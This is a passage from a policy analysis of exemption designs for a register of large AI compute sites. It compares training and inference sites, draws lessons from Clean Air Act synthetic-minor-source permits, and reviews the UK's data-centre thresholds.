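The listed-use design encourages owners to stretch the listed use, for example by calling a language model part of a recommender. Owners of other supposedly harmless systems, such as those for translation or weather forecasting, would ask for their systems to be added to the list, and each addition would give officials another boundary to enforce.

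### Four sites under the six designs

Four hypothetical sites each have an installed capacity of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Three of them each have 120,000 H100s joined by the same kind of fast network. The first trains new models on all its chips. The second serves a chatbot and trains nothing. The third runs a recommender system and retrains it on all its chips for eight hours every night. The fourth site also serves a chatbot, but training a large model on its chips would be impractical.

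| Design | Training cluster | Chat-serving fleet | Recommender fleet | Inference-only chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Full form | Full form | Full form | Full form |
| Full exemption | Full form | Nothing | Full form | Nothing |
| Declaration with notice | Full form | Declaration | Full form | Declaration |
| Short form for inference | Full form | Short form | Full form | Short form |
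| Hardware exemption | Full form | Full form | Full form | Nothing |
| Listed low-risk use | Full form | Full form | Nothing | Full form |

The recommender fleet gets no relief under any design based on inference, because nightly retraining leaves its inference share at 67%. The listed-use design exempts it completely but requires the full form from the site whose chips cannot train. That would be strange for a register meant to warn of training, though it makes more sense if officials are mainly worried about what models do once running. If the law counted only the training of general-purpose models as training, the recommender fleet would be treated the same as the chat-serving fleet under the full exemption, the declaration and the short form.

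The two chatbot sites do the same work, and only the hardware exemption treats them differently. The reason to do so is that the owner of the H100s could decide to train a model and switch every chip from serving to training on the same day.

Under the full exemption, the site's inference share over the previous 90 days stays at or above 80% for the first 18 days of the run. By then the chips have performed about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The owner has to register from the 19th day, about six days before the run reaches 10²⁶ operations, but the run would end before any reasonable deadline for filing the form. Officials would have no record of the site until the owner registered.

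With the short form, regulators would not learn of a switch to training any sooner, but they would already know where the site was, how many chips it had and whom to call. With the declaration and advance notice, they would know before the training run began, provided the owner obeyed the law. If the owner did not, the declaration would be only as useful as the details it contained.

The site with inference-only chips could not make this switch, so exempting it is much less risky. But it could still contribute to training elsewhere. If its owner used a third of the chips to generate rollouts for a distant cluster, the inference share would fall to 67%, and the owner would have to file the full form under the three designs that measure that share. The site would keep the hardware exemption because its chips would be the same.

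### Enforceable limits under the Clean Air Act

US air pollution law has long dealt with a similar problem, since a plant can usually pollute more than it does. The Clean Air Act places heavier duties on a "major source", generally a plant with the potential to emit at least 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. Lower thresholds apply to some pollutants and to areas with bad air. The federal definition, in eCFR's *§ 70.2 Definitions*, bases this potential on the plant's maximum capacity under its physical and operational design. A plant can therefore exceed the threshold even if its actual emissions are below it, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025).

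The owner can avoid major-source status by accepting an enforceable limit on how the plant operates. Suppose a data center has 20 diesel generators for emergencies, and each emits 40 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. If they ran all year, they would emit about 3,500 tons. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepts 500 hours a year as a default for emergency generators, according to its *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, which brings the figure down to

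20 × 40 × 500 ÷ 2,000 = 200 tons.

That is still above 100 tons. If the owner accepts a permit that limits each generator to 200 hours a year, potential emissions fall to 80 tons and the site is no longer a major source.

Regulators call such a plant a synthetic minor source. In 2019 the United States had 27,498 synthetic minor sources and 12,282 major sources, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021). S&P Global reports that data centers and their power suppliers often rely on minor-source permits for backup generators and other power sources.

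A promised limit may not count if officials can't verify it. *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting* (Hunt and Seitz, 1989), an EPA memorandum that the agency still lists for data centers, describes a case against Louisiana-Pacific. The company's permit capped carbon monoxide emissions at 78 tons a year and volatile organic compound emissions at 101.5 tons. The judge refused to count these caps because officials could hardly verify a plant's total emissions. He contrasted them with limits on operating hours or materials, which officials can check against production and purchasing records.

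Hunt and Seitz also advise that a limit should generally cover no more than a month, so that officials don't have to wait a year to establish a violation. Where production varies unpredictably, a longer rolling period may be acceptable, but never a calendar year. The owner must keep logs that inspectors can examine.

Other provisions deal with owners who accept a limit only to escape review. If an owner later relaxes the limit and the plant becomes a major source for that reason alone, the stricter review applies as though construction had not begun. Illinois has the same provision in its rules (Illinois General Assembly's *Relaxation of a Source-Specific Limitation*). If the owner never meant to respect the limit, the EPA treats the permit as void from the start. Hunt and Seitz give the example of a 12.5-megawatt generating unit that the owner designed to run continuously but agreed to run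 for only 240 hours a year. Officials can check the owner's funding applications and demand forecasts for evidence of its real intentions.

### An equivalent limit on training

A register could likewise treat every large site as a potential training site unless its owner accepted a limit. A promise not to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train any model would resemble the caps the judge rejected, because an inspector who arrived halfway through a training run could not know its final total. A limit on accelerator-hours used for training would be closer to a limit on operating hours, and the operator's software already assigns chips to jobs.

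Suppose the owner of the chat-serving fleet agrees to use no more than 500,000 H100-hours for training in any 30 days. At 40% utilization, the site could perform at most

500,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

in that time. This is enough for two fine-tuning jobs a month of the size that Erben and colleagues estimated for the largest Llama 3 model, but the site would need more than 11 years to reach 10²⁶. The 80% test, by contrast, would allow 17 million H100-hours in the same 30 days, and the allowance would grow with the site. A fixed limit does not grow, and the owner cannot loosen it by adding chips for serving. The permit would have to convert the hours for newer chips, which do more work in an hour.

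An exemption could also adapt the rule on relaxing limits by requiring an owner that wanted to exceed 500,000 hours to first file the full form and wait for the notice period to end, as though the site were new. Officials could treat the agreement as void if the owner was telling investors that it would soon train a frontier model at the site.

The Clean Air Act counts physical limits as well as operating limits, and a register could do the same. A site without fast links between servers would have a low potential for large-scale training until its owner installed them. An inspector can check a network much more easily than a workload. However, slow links do not prevent a site from generating rollouts.

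### Where the comparison fails

The owner of a synthetic minor source avoids a slow and expensive review but still has a permit, so at least one agency knows where the source is, what equipment it has and what limits the owner has accepted. The precedent therefore supports giving inference sites lighter duties in return for a limit, but not leaving them off the register.

Another difference is that harm from air pollution builds gradually. A plant that emits 101 tons does only slightly more damage than one that emits 99, and officials who catch a violation in its second month can prevent most of the year's excess. A training run may do no harm until it is nearly finished, but its weights can then be copied, so a fine or a retroactive review cannot undo a violation discovered a week after the run ends. A monthly limit is short by the standards of air pollution regulation, but the chat-serving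 fleet could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than a month. To act in time, officials would need to see the logs weekly or receive an automatic alert.

Use is also harder to verify for chips than for generators. A generator's fuel use can be checked against the supplier's invoices and its running hours against a meter, but the record of which chips were training usually comes only from the operator. The Act also groups equipment on adjacent properties under common control, which suits smokestacks. But a developer can spread one training run over sites hundreds of miles apart, and each might stay within its own limit, so a limit on training would have to cover all the sites that contribute to a run.

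Experience under the Act suggests that officials may write such limits badly. The EPA Office of Inspector General reviewed 30 permits for 16 natural gas sites in Colorado and Oklahoma, and 23 of the permits did not fully follow the agency's guidance on enforceability. The permits contained 523 limits, 55 of which lacked enough monitoring to show whether pollution controls worked as well as the permit assumed. In Oklahoma, 26 limits had no method for judging compliance. The sample is small and covers a single industry, but the same office's later report, *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies...* (2024), described failures to track the synthetic minor sources with the highest emissions. A regulator of AI training would start without the decades of practice that air regulators had by then.

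### Thresholds by use in the UK

The UK is close to adopting a law that sets different capacity thresholds for data centers depending on their use, although it does not distinguish training from inference. The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as the government introduced it, applies to data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt. Rated IT load is the maximum electrical power available to the computing equipment. The threshold rises to 10 megawatts for a site run on an "enterprise basis", which means its sole purpose is to provide IT services for its owner's or manager's own organization. The government's policy paper *Data centres* (2026) gives the same two figures.

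The bill is not yet law. The House of Lords is due to consider the latest House of Commons amendments on December 7, 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

The bill treats enterprise sites more gently because it aims to protect services from cyberattacks and breakdowns. If a shared data center fails, many organizations may lose their systems at once. The policy paper cites two data centers serving a hospital trust that failed in a heatwave in July 2022, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals.

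For AI, the thresholds could have the opposite effect to an inference exemption. A developer that used its own data center only to train models for its own research would probably qualify for the 10-megawatt threshold, while a company that rented space to customers for running models would face the 1-megawatt one. The difference has little effect on frontier-scale sites, which exceed both thresholds many times over. A briefing for members of Parliament by Clark (2026), also titled *Data centres*, describes AI data centers as a separate type, specialized for AI development, but the bill's thresholds don't use that category.

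It is much easier to check whether a site serves only its owner than whether its chips are training models, because serving outside customers produces contracts and invoices. The bill can also partly cover some sites that its thresholds miss. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the technology department, told a committee that capacity was a proxy, and that smaller data centers supplying essential services could come partly under the bill's rules for critical suppliers (quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026)). A register with an exemption could give officials a similar power to require a particular exempt site to register.

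The bill's reporting deadlines would be too long to give warning of a training run. Operators would have three months after designation to give basic details to Ofcom, the communications regulator. In 90 days, 120,000 H100s could perform almost 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

Legislators could copy the tenfold difference and set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second for most sites but 10²¹ for inference-dominated ones. This would exempt medium-sized services and keep the very largest on the register. But an inference-dominated site just under the higher threshold would have about a million H100s. If its owner switched them all to training at 40% utilization, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in three days.
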